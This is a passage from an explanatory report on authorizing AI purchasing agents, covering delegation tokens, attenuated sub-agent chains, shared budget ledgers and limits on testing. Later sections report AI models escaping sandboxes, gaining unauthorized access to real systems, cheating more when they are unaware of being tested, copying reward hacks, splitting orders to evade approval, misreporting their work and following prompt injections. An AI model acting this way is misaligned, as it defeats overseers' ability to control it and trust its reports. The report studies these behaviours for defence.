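- **Only what everyone in the group may do.** The manager's limit falls to $500 whenever the intern is in the chat.
- **Whatever the person making the request may do.** This is usually the most sensible rule, but it doesn't settle what to do when several people shape one order.

South reports that no popular protocol supports agents shared in this way. OAuth and OpenID Connect were designed for one user authorizing access, and the delegation token above also has one subject. The older theory from Lampson and colleagues is more flexible because it can express a joint request, written A ∧ B, which counts only if both A and B make it. The supplier could use such a rule to require both a manager and a finance officer for large orders. But someone still has to decide whether the manager's request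 for laptops and the intern's "go ahead" amount to a joint request for monitors.

Even if the agent uses the right token for each request, its context can carry information from one person to another. Suppose the agent reads a confidential price agreement for the manager, and then the intern asks what discount the company gets. The agent can answer from its context without opening the file again, so no service checks whether the intern is allowed to see the agreement.

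The company could give the agent a separate context and token for each person. South and colleagues suggest a similar separation between one person's work and private life, using separate credentials so that services can reject a task that mixes the two. Separate contexts would prevent the leak about the discount, but the agent could no longer follow the group's conversation, which was the reason for sharing one agent. As a compromise, the agent could read the shared chat but fetch confidential files in a separate context, while the surrounding software chooses the token based on who sent the message. The software must then also control what the agent brings back to the chat.

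### Whether agents raise a new problem

A sceptic could reply that none of this is special to AI. South and colleagues write that delegating to an agent needn't differ much in practice from letting a calendar application read a user's calendar, although they think agents need more care. Blackburn and colleagues point out that a finance director can also act on a delegation that the company has since changed, and they call the problem with agents "operationally urgent rather than novel". A human assistant told to buy suitable laptops also has to interpret the word "suitable", and the supplier rarely asks what the manager meant.

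The reply is right that the supplier has to check who is acting, for whom and with what permission, whether the order comes from an application, an assistant or an agent. Hardy's compiler shows that even fixed code can misuse its authority when that authority comes from two sources.

Broad permissions are riskier for an agent than for an ordinary application because the agent is more likely to use them in a way that nobody planned. A calendar application with permission to read every appointment may only ever display them, because that is all its developers wrote it to do. An agent with the same permission, and access to email, might mention a confidential meeting to a supplier while arranging a delivery.

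An agent is more like a human assistant, who also chooses what to do. Assistants can misunderstand instructions, and fraudsters sometimes trick them into changing a delivery address. Agents and assistants can both ask questions when an instruction is unclear, and a capable model may know more about laptops than a new assistant does. But an assistant could lose their job over a mistake, and a mistake can spread much faster if 200 copies of an agent are working from the same badly drafted permission.

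Companies can therefore keep the older ideas about delegation, but they can't safely give an agent the same permissions they gave older software. A scope such as "place orders" is acceptable for the toner script because its code orders only four kinds of cartridge. The purchasing agent's permission has to include the kind of limits that the script has in its code.

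## Following authority through sub-agents

The delegation token for the laptop order covers only the step from the employee to the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent might then create one sub-agent to compare prices, another to read warranties and a third to order from the second supplier. That supplier receives an order from software the employee has never heard of, and has to work out whether the employee's authority extends to that sub-agent.

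### How creating a sub-agent differs from starting a process

The toner script might start a second process to email its order, but an engineer chose that step when writing the script, and the operating system normally runs the new process under the script's account. An employee who needs help asks a colleague, whose account and spending limit the company has already set.

A parent agent decides while it runs how many sub-agents to create, what to tell them and how much authority to pass on. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) contrasts this with older delegated workflows, in which designers define every change of authority beforehand.

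The parent also writes the instructions, usually as ordinary sentences, so a condition can be lost each time a task is delegated. For example, it might tell three sub-agents to "buy suitable laptops, budget $60,000" without saying that they must share the $60,000.

Some sub-agents belong to other organisations. The company might use an outside firm's agent to compare prices, and that agent might create its own sub-agents. If each one gets a copy of the purchasing agent's token, which is the simplest way to give them access, the price checker can also place orders. South warned in 2025 that agents were building such chains without clear ways to reduce the authority passed from one agent to the next.

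*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) separates communication from authority. In its system, one agent can send another any message, but the recipient can act on outside systems only if it holds its own permission to do so.

### The rule that authority may only narrow

Scope attenuation is the rule that each further delegation may narrow permissions but never widen them. For a parent token P and a child token C, it requires:

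```
permissions(C) ⊆ permissions(P)
expiry(C)      ≤ expiry(P)
```

A parent may pass on all of its authority, since a set is a subset of itself. If every delegation follows this subset rule, the last sub-agent can't have more authority than the first agent, however long the chain is.

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), a draft for the IETF, requires each child token to include every limit in its parent token, at least as strictly. A missing limit counts as unlimited, which is looser than the parent's limit, so a sub-agent can't escape the $60,000 maximum by leaving it out. The software builds each child token from the overlap between what the parent token allows and what the sub-agent requests. If the parent can spend $60,000 until 17:00 and a hijacked sub-agent asks for $100,000 until midnight, the sub-agent gets at most $60,000 until 17:00.

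Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use a different version, in which the child keeps exactly the same action and resource, and its budget and lifetime can't grow. The number of further delegations allowed must fall at every step, so every chain must end. Under this version, a purchasing agent can't turn permission to order laptops into permission to compare prices. It needs a separate permission to compare prices and has to delegate that one.

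Comparing two permissions is easy when they are amounts or times. It is harder for kinds of action, because *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that which one counts as broader depends on the field. For example, somebody has to decide whether "order laptops" includes refurbished ones. Asor's draft compares names mechanically, so `laptops.*` covers `laptops.order` but not `laptops-used.order`. Every verifier therefore gets the same answer, but whoever chose the names had to decide beforehand whether to include refurbished laptops.

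### Asking a server at each step

One way to enforce the rule is to repeat the token exchange described earlier. Each time an agent delegates, its software requests a new token for the sub-agent from an authorization server, which checks that the new token grants no more authority than the old one. The new token can list the earlier agents as nested entries in its actor field.

The supplier can read this list but shouldn't base its decision on it. Under the token exchange standard, as Asor notes, a recipient considers only the token's main fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are included as history. The supplier can check that the server signed the final token, but it has to trust that the server narrowed authority at every earlier step.

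In return, the server can refuse a new token if the employee left the company this morning, and it can count how many sub-agents the purchasing agent has created. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, objects that every delegation needs a round trip to the server and fails whenever the server is down.

Transaction tokens are a related proposal for requests that pass through several services inside one organisation. They carry the same facts about the request from service to service, so the last one can still identify who started it. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, records the agent in a new field and its principal in an existing one. This would help within the company's own systems, but Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, points out that the tokens neither narrow authority at each step nor work between organisations that share no authorization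 server. Another IETF draft, on identity chaining, covers requests that cross between organisations, but according to Asor it doesn't prove that authority narrowed along the way.

### Narrowing a token offline

The alternative is to let whoever holds a token narrow it without asking anyone. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, do this with a keyed hash called an HMAC, which nobody can calculate without the key:

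1. The issuer has a secret key k. It creates a macaroon with an identifier and the value s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier).
2. The purchasing agent adds a condition, such as "no more than $25,000", and calculates s₁ = HMAC(s₀, condition).
3. It gives the sub-agent the identifier, the condition and s₁, but keeps s₀.
4. The sub-agent can add further conditions in the same way.
5. The verifier, which also has k, recalculates the whole series. If the last value matches, it checks the order against every condition.

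The sub-agent can't remove the $25,000 condition because it would need s₀, which nobody can work out from s₁. But the verifier needs the secret key, and anyone with that key can make new macaroons, so the company would have to trust the laptop supplier not to write its own orders.

Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures instead. Each holder adds a signed block to the token, and the supplier checks the blocks starting from the company's public key, which can't be used to create tokens. Biscuit expresses its conditions in Datalog, a small logic language. To avoid making every verifier run a Datalog engine, Niyikiza and Asor both propose chains of ordinary signed tokens with a fixed set of condition types.

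| Method | When an agent must contact a server | Who could forge a grant | What the supplier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | At every delegation | The authorization server | The final token only |
| Macaroon | For the first token | Anyone who can verify it | Every condition, but not who added it |
| Biscuit or signed token chain | For the first token | Whoever holds the company's root key | Every condition and the key that signed it |

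Offline narrowing is valuable when the authorization server is unavailable, or when the agents belong to organisations with no server in common. Supporters often stress its speed, but that is probably its weakest advantage. Prakash measured a two-agent task in which the language model's calls took 2,747 milliseconds. An authorization server that took 50 milliseconds at each of three steps would add only about 5% to that time.

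### A three-step chain

Suppose the purchasing agent hands the second supplier's part of the order to a sourcing sub-agent, which creates an ordering sub-agent to make the purchase. In a signed token chain, the three tokens might look like this:

| Token | Signed by | Issued to | Permission | Limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company | Purchasing agent | `laptops.*` | $60,000 | 17:00 |
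| 1 | Purchasing agent | Sourcing sub-agent | `laptops.quote`, `laptops.order` | $25,000 | 12:00 |
| 2 | Sourcing sub-agent | Ordering sub-agent | `laptops.order` | $23,400 | 10:15 |

Tokens 1 and 2 also contain a hash of the token before them. The ordering sub-agent sends all three with its order for 15 laptops, and the supplier follows the check in Asor's draft:

1. It verifies the signature on every token, using the company's public key for token 0.
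2. It hashes each parent token and compares the result with the hash in the child.
3. It checks that the tokens are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and that the chain isn't longer than token 0 allows.
4. It checks that each token's authority is within its parent's.
5. It checks that no token has expired and that no child outlasts its parent.
6. It asks the ordering sub-agent to prove that it holds the private key for token 2.
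7. It looks up each token in a saved list of withdrawn tokens.
8. It checks that the order itself, 15 laptops for $23,400, is within token 2.

If somebody removes token 1 to hide the sourcing sub-agent, the supplier will find that the hash in token 2 doesn't match token 0. Replacing token 1 with a more permissive one fails for the same reason. If the ordering sub-agent changes its own limit to $60,000, the signature on token 2 is no longer valid. The sourcing sub-agent could sign a new token 2 with a $60,000 limit and a correct hash, but the supplier would reject it at step 4 because token 1 allows only $25,000.

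Asor's September text requires a valid signature on each child token but doesn't specify whose. Anyone who obtained a copy of token 1 could calculate its hash and sign a child token, so the supplier also needs to check that the key named in token 1 signed token 2. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the Chinese technology company Huawei, makes the link between that key and the child token's signature explicit.

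Narrowing a token also leaves the broader one valid. When Niyikiza announced the June draft on an IETF mailing list, a reviewer named Neil asked what would stop a sub-agent from sending the original token back to an agent higher up the chain. The sub-agent has a copy because the supplier needs to see the whole chain. Asor's answer is to tie every token to its holder's key and keep lifetimes short, so a copied parent token is of little use to anyone else.

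A delegation chain can't reveal a sub-agent if the agents never create a link for it. If the purchasing agent shares its private key with a sub-agent, or forwards the sub-agent's orders as its own, the supplier sees only one agent with a valid token.

### How narrow permissions add up

Suppose each agent creates three sub-agents, over three levels, so that the bottom level has 27. Those 27 place the orders, and each has a token with a limit of $20,000. Each token's limit is within the original $60,000, every signature is valid, and every chain passes all eight steps above, but together the 27 could spend $540,000.

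The real exposure may be larger, because nothing in the tokens restricts an agent to three sub-agents. Asor's draft limits the length of a chain but lets whoever runs the system decide how many sub-agents each agent can have. Each of Prakash's tokens has its own budget ceiling, but the verifier doesn't add up spending across tokens.

Companies already face a similar risk with people, since 27 employees with cards limited to $20,000 each could also spend $540,000. But the company knows how many cards it has issued, the employees know they will have to explain the bill, and coordinating would take them a while. The purchasing agent can issue all 27 permissions within a second in response to a badly worded instruction.

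Dividing the money in advance would fix this, but the company would end up with 27 laptops instead of 40. Each of the 27 sub-agents would get $2,222, which is enough for one laptop at $1,420 but not two, and $21,660 would be left over in amounts too small to use. Sub-agents could return what they don't need, but somebody would have to keep track of it.

Several sub-agents can share a permission to read prices without using it up, but money spent by one is no longer available to the others. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore treats narrowing permissions and conserving a budget as separate requirements. It cites an earlier catalogue of 63 cases in which production systems overran their budgets.

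### Reserving money before spending it

A shared budget needs a shared record of what is left. Blackburn and colleagues include one in the Authority Protocol, the ChainIT design that reserves money before a payment. It works roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes a payment, and the system records its exact details, including the payee and amount.
2. The system checks the agent's authority, the company's policy and whether anyone has withdrawn either.
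3. A ledger reserves the amount, so that no other request can use it.
4. If the payment is outside the agent's own limits, authorized people approve those exact details, and the system repeats its checks.
5. The system issues a credential that works once, for this payment only, and expires within seconds or minutes.
6. The software connected to the bank compares the payment instruction with the approved details, uses up the credential and sends the payment.

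In the paper's example, an agent has $5,000 of its monthly limit left when it makes two $4,000 requests simultaneously. The ledger handles them one after the other, so one succeeds and the other fails for lack of funds. If the 27 sub-agents shared such a ledger, the first three $20,000 orders would use up the $60,000 and the ledger would refuse the fourth.

Blackburn and colleagues report no measurements, and the agent in their example isn't allowed to delegate further, so the example doesn't show the ledger working with a tree of sub-agents. Such a ledger helps only if every payment passes through it.

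Failures make the record harder to keep than it first appears. Zhu and Wang describe a budget for two purchases, one each for workers A and B:

1. B makes its purchase.
2. A sends a payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controlling software assumes that A has failed and returns A's share to the budget.
4. B uses the returned share for another purchase.
5. A's original payment goes through late.

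The workers have now made three purchases with authority for two, although each decision looked reasonable at the time. Waiting longer before step 3 wouldn't solve this, because a lost reply looks the same as a failed payment however long the software waits. Zhu and Wang instead keep the money reserved until the payment system confirms either that the payment went through or that it didn't and never will. If nobody can find out, the company has to write that part of the budget off. At every moment, the following must hold:

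```
available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued
```

Any such system also has a proven limit. If two groups of sub-agents lose contact with each other and both can still spend the same last dollar, they may overspend. Each group can safely keep spending only from money set aside for it beforehand. The company therefore has to choose between a shared ledger, which agents must be able to reach, and separate budgets, which leave some money unused.

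Zhu and Wang checked their design with automated searches of small cases and by deliberately crashing a two-process test system. They haven't tried it in production. Their guarantee also assumes that agents can't reach the payment system by any other route.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget for the whole session that covers money, irreversible actions, computing cost and the number of delegation steps. The surrounding infrastructure tracks what has been used, and the agents can't negotiate the budget.

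Offline checking is much less useful when agents share a budget. A supplier can verify a chain of tokens without contacting anyone, but it or the payment company has to ask whoever keeps the ledger whether $23,400 is still available.

### What tests of delegation chains have found

Prakash built a working system, the Agent Identity Protocol, on top of Biscuit. In one example, an orchestrating agent with $5.00 passes $0.50 to a research agent, which passes $0.10 to a short-lived helper. The helper then adds a signed record that it spent $0.03. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and checking a chain of five delegations takes less than a millisecond. In ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to tasks lasting about 2.7 seconds.

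Prakash's security test ran six attacks 100 times each, including expired tokens, altered tokens and attempts to use a tool outside the delegated scope. The system rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six attacks. They did not stop a delegation beyond the permitted depth or one with no stated purpose, because they have no rules about either.

The number makes the result look more impressive than it is, since the test mostly confirms that the software enforces its own rules. An agent can also satisfy the rule about purpose with any text, because the verifier checks only that the field isn't empty. Prakash accepts that the tokens can't stop a malicious agent from misusing the permissions it has.

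AGENTCAP gave similar results on a smaller scale. It handled a three-level chain in a median of 0.15 milliseconds and rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. However, all the agents worked under one policy engine. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave to future work the harder case of delegation between separately run organisations, which the laptop supplier faces.

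*SentinelAgent* (2026) requires a chain to begin with a human user and each recipient to be the next sender. This definition fits the laptop order better than the nightly restocking, which no particular person starts.

### Software and instance identifiers

A sound delegation chain is still ambiguous if a name in it could refer to more than one agent. In OAuth, a client identifier usually names an application, so 39 sub-agents running copies of the same application can be as hard to tell apart as the 200 agents that shared a key. A July draft from the IETF (2026) proposes that each running instance prove its own identity to the authorization server, which would then put that identity in the token's actor field.

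After the OAuth and WIMSE groups' joint session on this question at the IETF's 127th meeting, Flanagan asked what a service dealing with a sub-agent needs to know, and doubted that everyone in a transaction needs every answer. A service can sometimes confirm that an agent has authority without learning which person gave it. Full delegation chains can reveal a lot. In Prakash's example, the search tool can read the names of the agents involved and the purpose, "research query: climate policy trends".

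The laptop supplier needs to identify the instance to stop one faulty sub-agent, but to enforce a total spending limit, it needs to know that all 27 orders come from the same original grant. Instance identifiers alone could make that limit harder to enforce, because a supplier that allowed $20,000 per instance would give each of the 27 instances its own limit.

### Whether a standard exists yet

Token exchange is a published standard, and a company can repeat it at every step. But the final service has no agreed way to verify that each step narrowed the authority. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for this in April 2026, and in June Niyikiza knew of no OAuth standard that defined such a method.

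Other proposals include Hassan's *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (2026), which puts the chain in a new header on each web request, and the IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), which adds a field in which each delegator confirms its own step. Asor hopes to merge their draft with two similar ones. According to the minutes of a June meeting of the IETF (2026) OAuth group, several people were using the acronym AIP for different things, and one question was "Can we collapse this to WIMSE identities and be done?" The September drafts by Asor and Hassan were still proposals by individuals.

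Until the groups agree, a supplier that wants to check every step has to settle on a format with each customer. For many jobs, the company can avoid this problem by letting sub-agents search and compare but not buy. They return their findings to the purchasing agent, which places every order. The supplier has one delegation to check, and the company can track spending in one place. Orders will go out more slowly than they would from 27 sub-agents, but the delay hardly matters for 40 laptops.

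## Judging what an authenticated agent will do

Even when the supplier knows which agent is calling, who sent it and what it may do, the supplier still has to judge whether the agent will use its permission sensibly. An engineer can easily judge this for the toner script by reading its code.

Even for conventional programs, identity is an imperfect guide to behavior, because programs have bugs and a large program may be too complicated for anyone to predict fully. But an engineer can usually reproduce a bug and remove it permanently.

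An agent's identity can establish which weights, prompt and tools it uses, but nobody can tell from these what it will do with a catalogue page it has never seen. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do. This unpredictability also makes a supplier's usual safeguards less effective. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) points out that rate limits and anomaly detection assume each credential belongs to one actor with consistent habits, which is not true of agents.

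### Where the variation comes from

Suppose the company gives its purchasing agent the same instruction on five mornings, and the agent buys a different set of items each time. The variation could have several causes, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | Example | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The agent orders now in one run and waits for stock in the next | Turn the randomness off |
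| Batching | A rounding difference decides between two equally good laptops | Use software that always adds numbers in the same order |
| Changed context | A note saved yesterday makes the agent prefer one brand | Start each job afresh, without the notes |
| Model update | The new version considers refurbished machines suitable | Stay on one version while the provider offers it |
| Hostile input | Hidden text on a web page changes the delivery address | Limit what the agent reads and check what it does |

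Sampling is deliberate. A model gives every possible next token a score z and turns the scores into probabilities using a temperature T:

```
probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j
```

Suppose the next token determines whether the agent orders or waits, with scores of 2.0 for "order" and 1.6 for "wait". The agent orders 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.2. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%.

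Batching can change a model's answer even at zero temperature. Model providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The purchasing agent's choice between two closely matched laptops could therefore depend on how busy the provider is.

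The other three causes would remain even if the company eliminated chance. A model update is easy to overlook because the agent keeps its name and credentials. Updates also don't improve every kind of conduct. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more often complied with system prompts instructing it to lie.

### Why a repeatable agent can still surprise

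Removing sampling and batching effects makes a run repeatable, so a company can replay a bad order or check that a change fixed the problem. But a repeatable run doesn't show what the agent will do when an employee writes "forty laptops, ideally this week" instead of "40 laptops".

The hash functions described earlier are an extreme example. They always produce the same hash for the same file, yet nobody can predict the hash of a new file without calculating it. Agents are much less erratic, and similar instructions usually lead to similar purchases, but we know this only from observing them. By contrast, an engineer can explain why the toner script will reorder whenever a cartridge falls below 10%, even at a reading the script has never received before.

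A live catalogue also rarely gives the agent the same input twice, because prices and stock change. Repeatability can make testing look more thorough than it is. If a company runs a fully repeatable agent 1,000 times on one unchanging instruction, it learns no more than it would from a single run.

### What clean tests can establish

Since nobody can read an agent's conduct from its code, the company has to test it. Suppose it runs n independent trials that resemble the agent's real work, and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

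```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the 200 purchasing agents from earlier, which together place about 6,000 orders a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 actions | Failures this allows per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 6 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | Fewer than 1 |

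The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 300 clean trials can't rule out 60 bad orders a day.

Long tasks are even harder to judge. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without an error. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to get 99.95% of steps right, and the company would need about 5,800 error-free test steps to support the 99.95% figure. These calculations assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster in a few runs, more runs will be error-free. An agent may also notice and correct a mistake, so a run with an error can still succeed.

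### How consistent agents are

Two agents with the same average success rate can behave quite differently. Suppose one has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes such agents using pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. For five runs, the first agent scores 59% and the second 90%. The second is easier to manage because the company can learn which tasks not to give it.

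A test that runs each task only once can't make this distinction. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore runs each task five times with identical settings and checks whether the scores stay in the same band. Before checking, it discards runs that failed for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as exhausted credit or a crashed test machine.

Two runs can also reach the same result in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures how consistent an agent's steps and costs are, as well as its results. The steps matter to a security team because an agent that buys the right laptops both times may have searched a price list on Monday and the finance director's email on Tuesday.

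*PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on each of 26 engineering design tasks. With the tasks held fixed, the 95% interval for the overall score was narrow, at 0.305 to 0.326. The paper warns that this interval doesn't predict the outcome of a new complete run, and it tested only one model with one set of tools. A steady average over 26 tasks is an even weaker guide to the result of the next single task, which is what a supplier receives.

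*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing and reporting each measure separately, including how often an agent attempts a prohibited action and is blocked. If a company counted only completed payments, an agent that tried 50 forbidden payments and was blocked every time would have a perfect record.

### When an attacker chooses the input

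The rule of three assumes that future inputs resemble the test inputs, and an attacker can make sure they don't. Suppose the purchasing agent mishandles one web page in 1,000. A tester who picks pages at random will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, but an attacker who finds one such page can put it in front of all 200 agents.

The attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95%. The company used the same arithmetic to claim a 1% bound after 300 clean trials.

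Prompt injection can reach an agent through anything it reads. The OpenID Foundation highlights tool descriptions, the short texts that explain each tool's purpose to a model. Security researchers have shown that a tool offering a "random fact of the day" could look harmless at first and later change its behaviour to steal data or manipulate other tools. A company that tested the tool before the change would have learned little about how it would behave afterward. In another demonstration, Invariant Labs extracted private keys and configuration files from the AI applications Claude Desktop and Cursor.

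Models may be getting harder to attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so the products may be more resistant. But a comparison with an older model doesn't show how often attacks succeed, and even a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks doesn't limit how well new attacks designed for this model could work.

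SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, compares prompt injection to holding a photograph up to a face scanner. Scanner designers expect such tricks and use several layers of defence. The comparison is a good argument for layering defences against prompt injection, but it is misleading about identity, because a photograph that fools the scanner lets the wrong person through, while a hijacked agent is still the one that was authenticated.

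### Tests that the agent recognises

An agent can also behave differently in use than in testing, even without an attacker. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape its sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the improvement came in controlled tests.

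An agent that escapes its sandbox may find and use somebody else's credential, and a service would then mistake the agent for that credential's owner. Because behavior can change like this between versions, a supplier learns little from hearing that an agent runs on "a Mythos model". But results from controlled tests don't predict how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary purchasing.

Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. For part of the evidence, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects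 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, those choices changed.

One small experiment suggests that telling an agent it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

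The work took a couple of days, this comparison used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, a company could run 300 clean trials and learn only how its agent behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

A model may also behave worse if it thinks nothing is at stake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. They also ran without the safeguards that released versions have.

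These cases were also hard to find. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Agents that copy one another

The agents described so far were tested alone, but the company's 200 copies might share notes or a record of past orders. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what can happen when agents share information like this, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. About four in five of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

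Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It was told not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, which an automated check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both groups had the same weights and credentials.

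Vaid then changed the record to find out what made agents copy:

- When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.
- When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.
- When one agent in a team's record had cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One honest warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2.

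The acceptance seems to have served partly as permission and partly as a worked example. Permission alone was enough for some agents. Among single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that also had an empty record but did not read that sentence.

In networks of 256 agents where each agent saw six neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, so the spread of cheating isn't inevitable.

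The agents' behavior also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result doesn't show that one company's models are reliably safer.

All the tasks involved programming, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. We don't know whether purchasing agents would behave the same way, but they plausibly might. Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for orders above $20,000. One agent avoids this by splitting a $23,400 order into orders of $12,480 and $10,920, and the system accepts both. If the other 199 agents can read that order history, they have an example to copy and an apparent precedent.

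The rule of three assumes that failures are independent. That assumption no longer holds if a company tests 300 agents separately, sees no failures, and then connects them in a way that lets one failure cause the next.

### Checking each action

The company doesn't have to predict everything its agent will do if it can check each action before the action takes effect. The rules for this can take the form of a behavioural contract, a statement in software of what must be true before, during and after an agent's work. Programmers have long written similar contracts for parts of conventional programs. One for the laptop order might look like this:

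```
before ordering:  the employee's grant is valid
                  the supplier is approved
always:           spent + reserved + this order ≤ $60,000
                  delivery goes to a company address
never:            change a supplier's bank details
if a rule fails:  refuse the action and ask the employee
```

The check would run as follows:

1. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, such as an order for 15 laptops at $23,400 with a delivery address.
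2. The software around the model sends the proposal to a policy checker, which is ordinary code.
3. The checker compares the proposal with the contract and with its own record of earlier orders.
4. It allows the action, refuses it or asks a person.
5. If it allows the action, a gateway obtains a short-lived token for that action only and sends the order.

The supplier can run its own check when the order arrives, although it sees only the orders sent to it.

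This method limits what the model can cause instead of predicting what it will do. If a malicious page persuades the agent to change the delivery address, the checker rejects the order without having to detect the malicious text or determine why the agent obeyed it. The OpenID Foundation argues for moving protections into conventional, testable code like this, and finds that developers often rely on instructions in the prompt instead.

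SpruceID recommends policy languages that allow formal verification, which means using mathematics to work out everything a policy could permit. Before the agent starts, a company could then prove that no sequence of orders can total more than $60,000, provided that every order passes through the checker. The proof can't show that the policy matches what the employee wants.

A check also reduces ordinary mistakes. If 1% of the 6,000 daily orders are bad and the checker independently catches 95% of them, three get through instead of 60. This calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker will look for the kind of bad order that the checker misses.

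### What the checks miss

Some bad orders break no rule, such as the 40 laptops with the wrong keyboard mentioned earlier.

A series of acceptable actions can also add up to an unacceptable one. The contract above would allow the split order from earlier, because it has no rule about approval. Even if the company required approval for orders above $20,000, both halves would pass. To catch this, the checker would have to treat orders to the same supplier within, say, a day as a single order, which would occasionally delay purchases that were actually separate.

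Permitted actions can carry harmful information. Every order has a field for delivery notes, and an agent trying to negotiate might use it to tell one supplier what another charges. A checker that only confirms the field contains fewer than 200 characters won't detect the disclosure.

The agent's account of its work needs checking too. peralice found that Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences mattered. A policy checker should therefore read the order itself and ignore the agent's summary. But the employee may see only the summary, and would still be misled if the agent wrongly reported that the second supplier offers the same warranty.

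A company could use a second model to judge things that rules can't express, such as whether a laptop is suitable. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment was very good at this, but it was checking for one well-defined kind of cheating. A reviewer that reads the same web pages as the purchasing agent could also follow the same hidden instruction, so the company should show it as little outside text as possible.

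Stricter checking takes more staff time. If the checker wrongly stops 2% of 6,000 legitimate orders a day, somebody has to review 120 of them. That person may start approving them out of habit, and a looser rule might then protect the company better than a strict one that nobody applies properly.

A flawed check can encourage the behavior it is meant to prevent. In Vaid's experiments, the automated check accepted the cheats, and the agents treated that acceptance as a guide to what they could do. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. For the laptop order, the company could review a sample of completed purchases against criteria that don't appear in the agent's instructions.

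### Whether people are any more predictable

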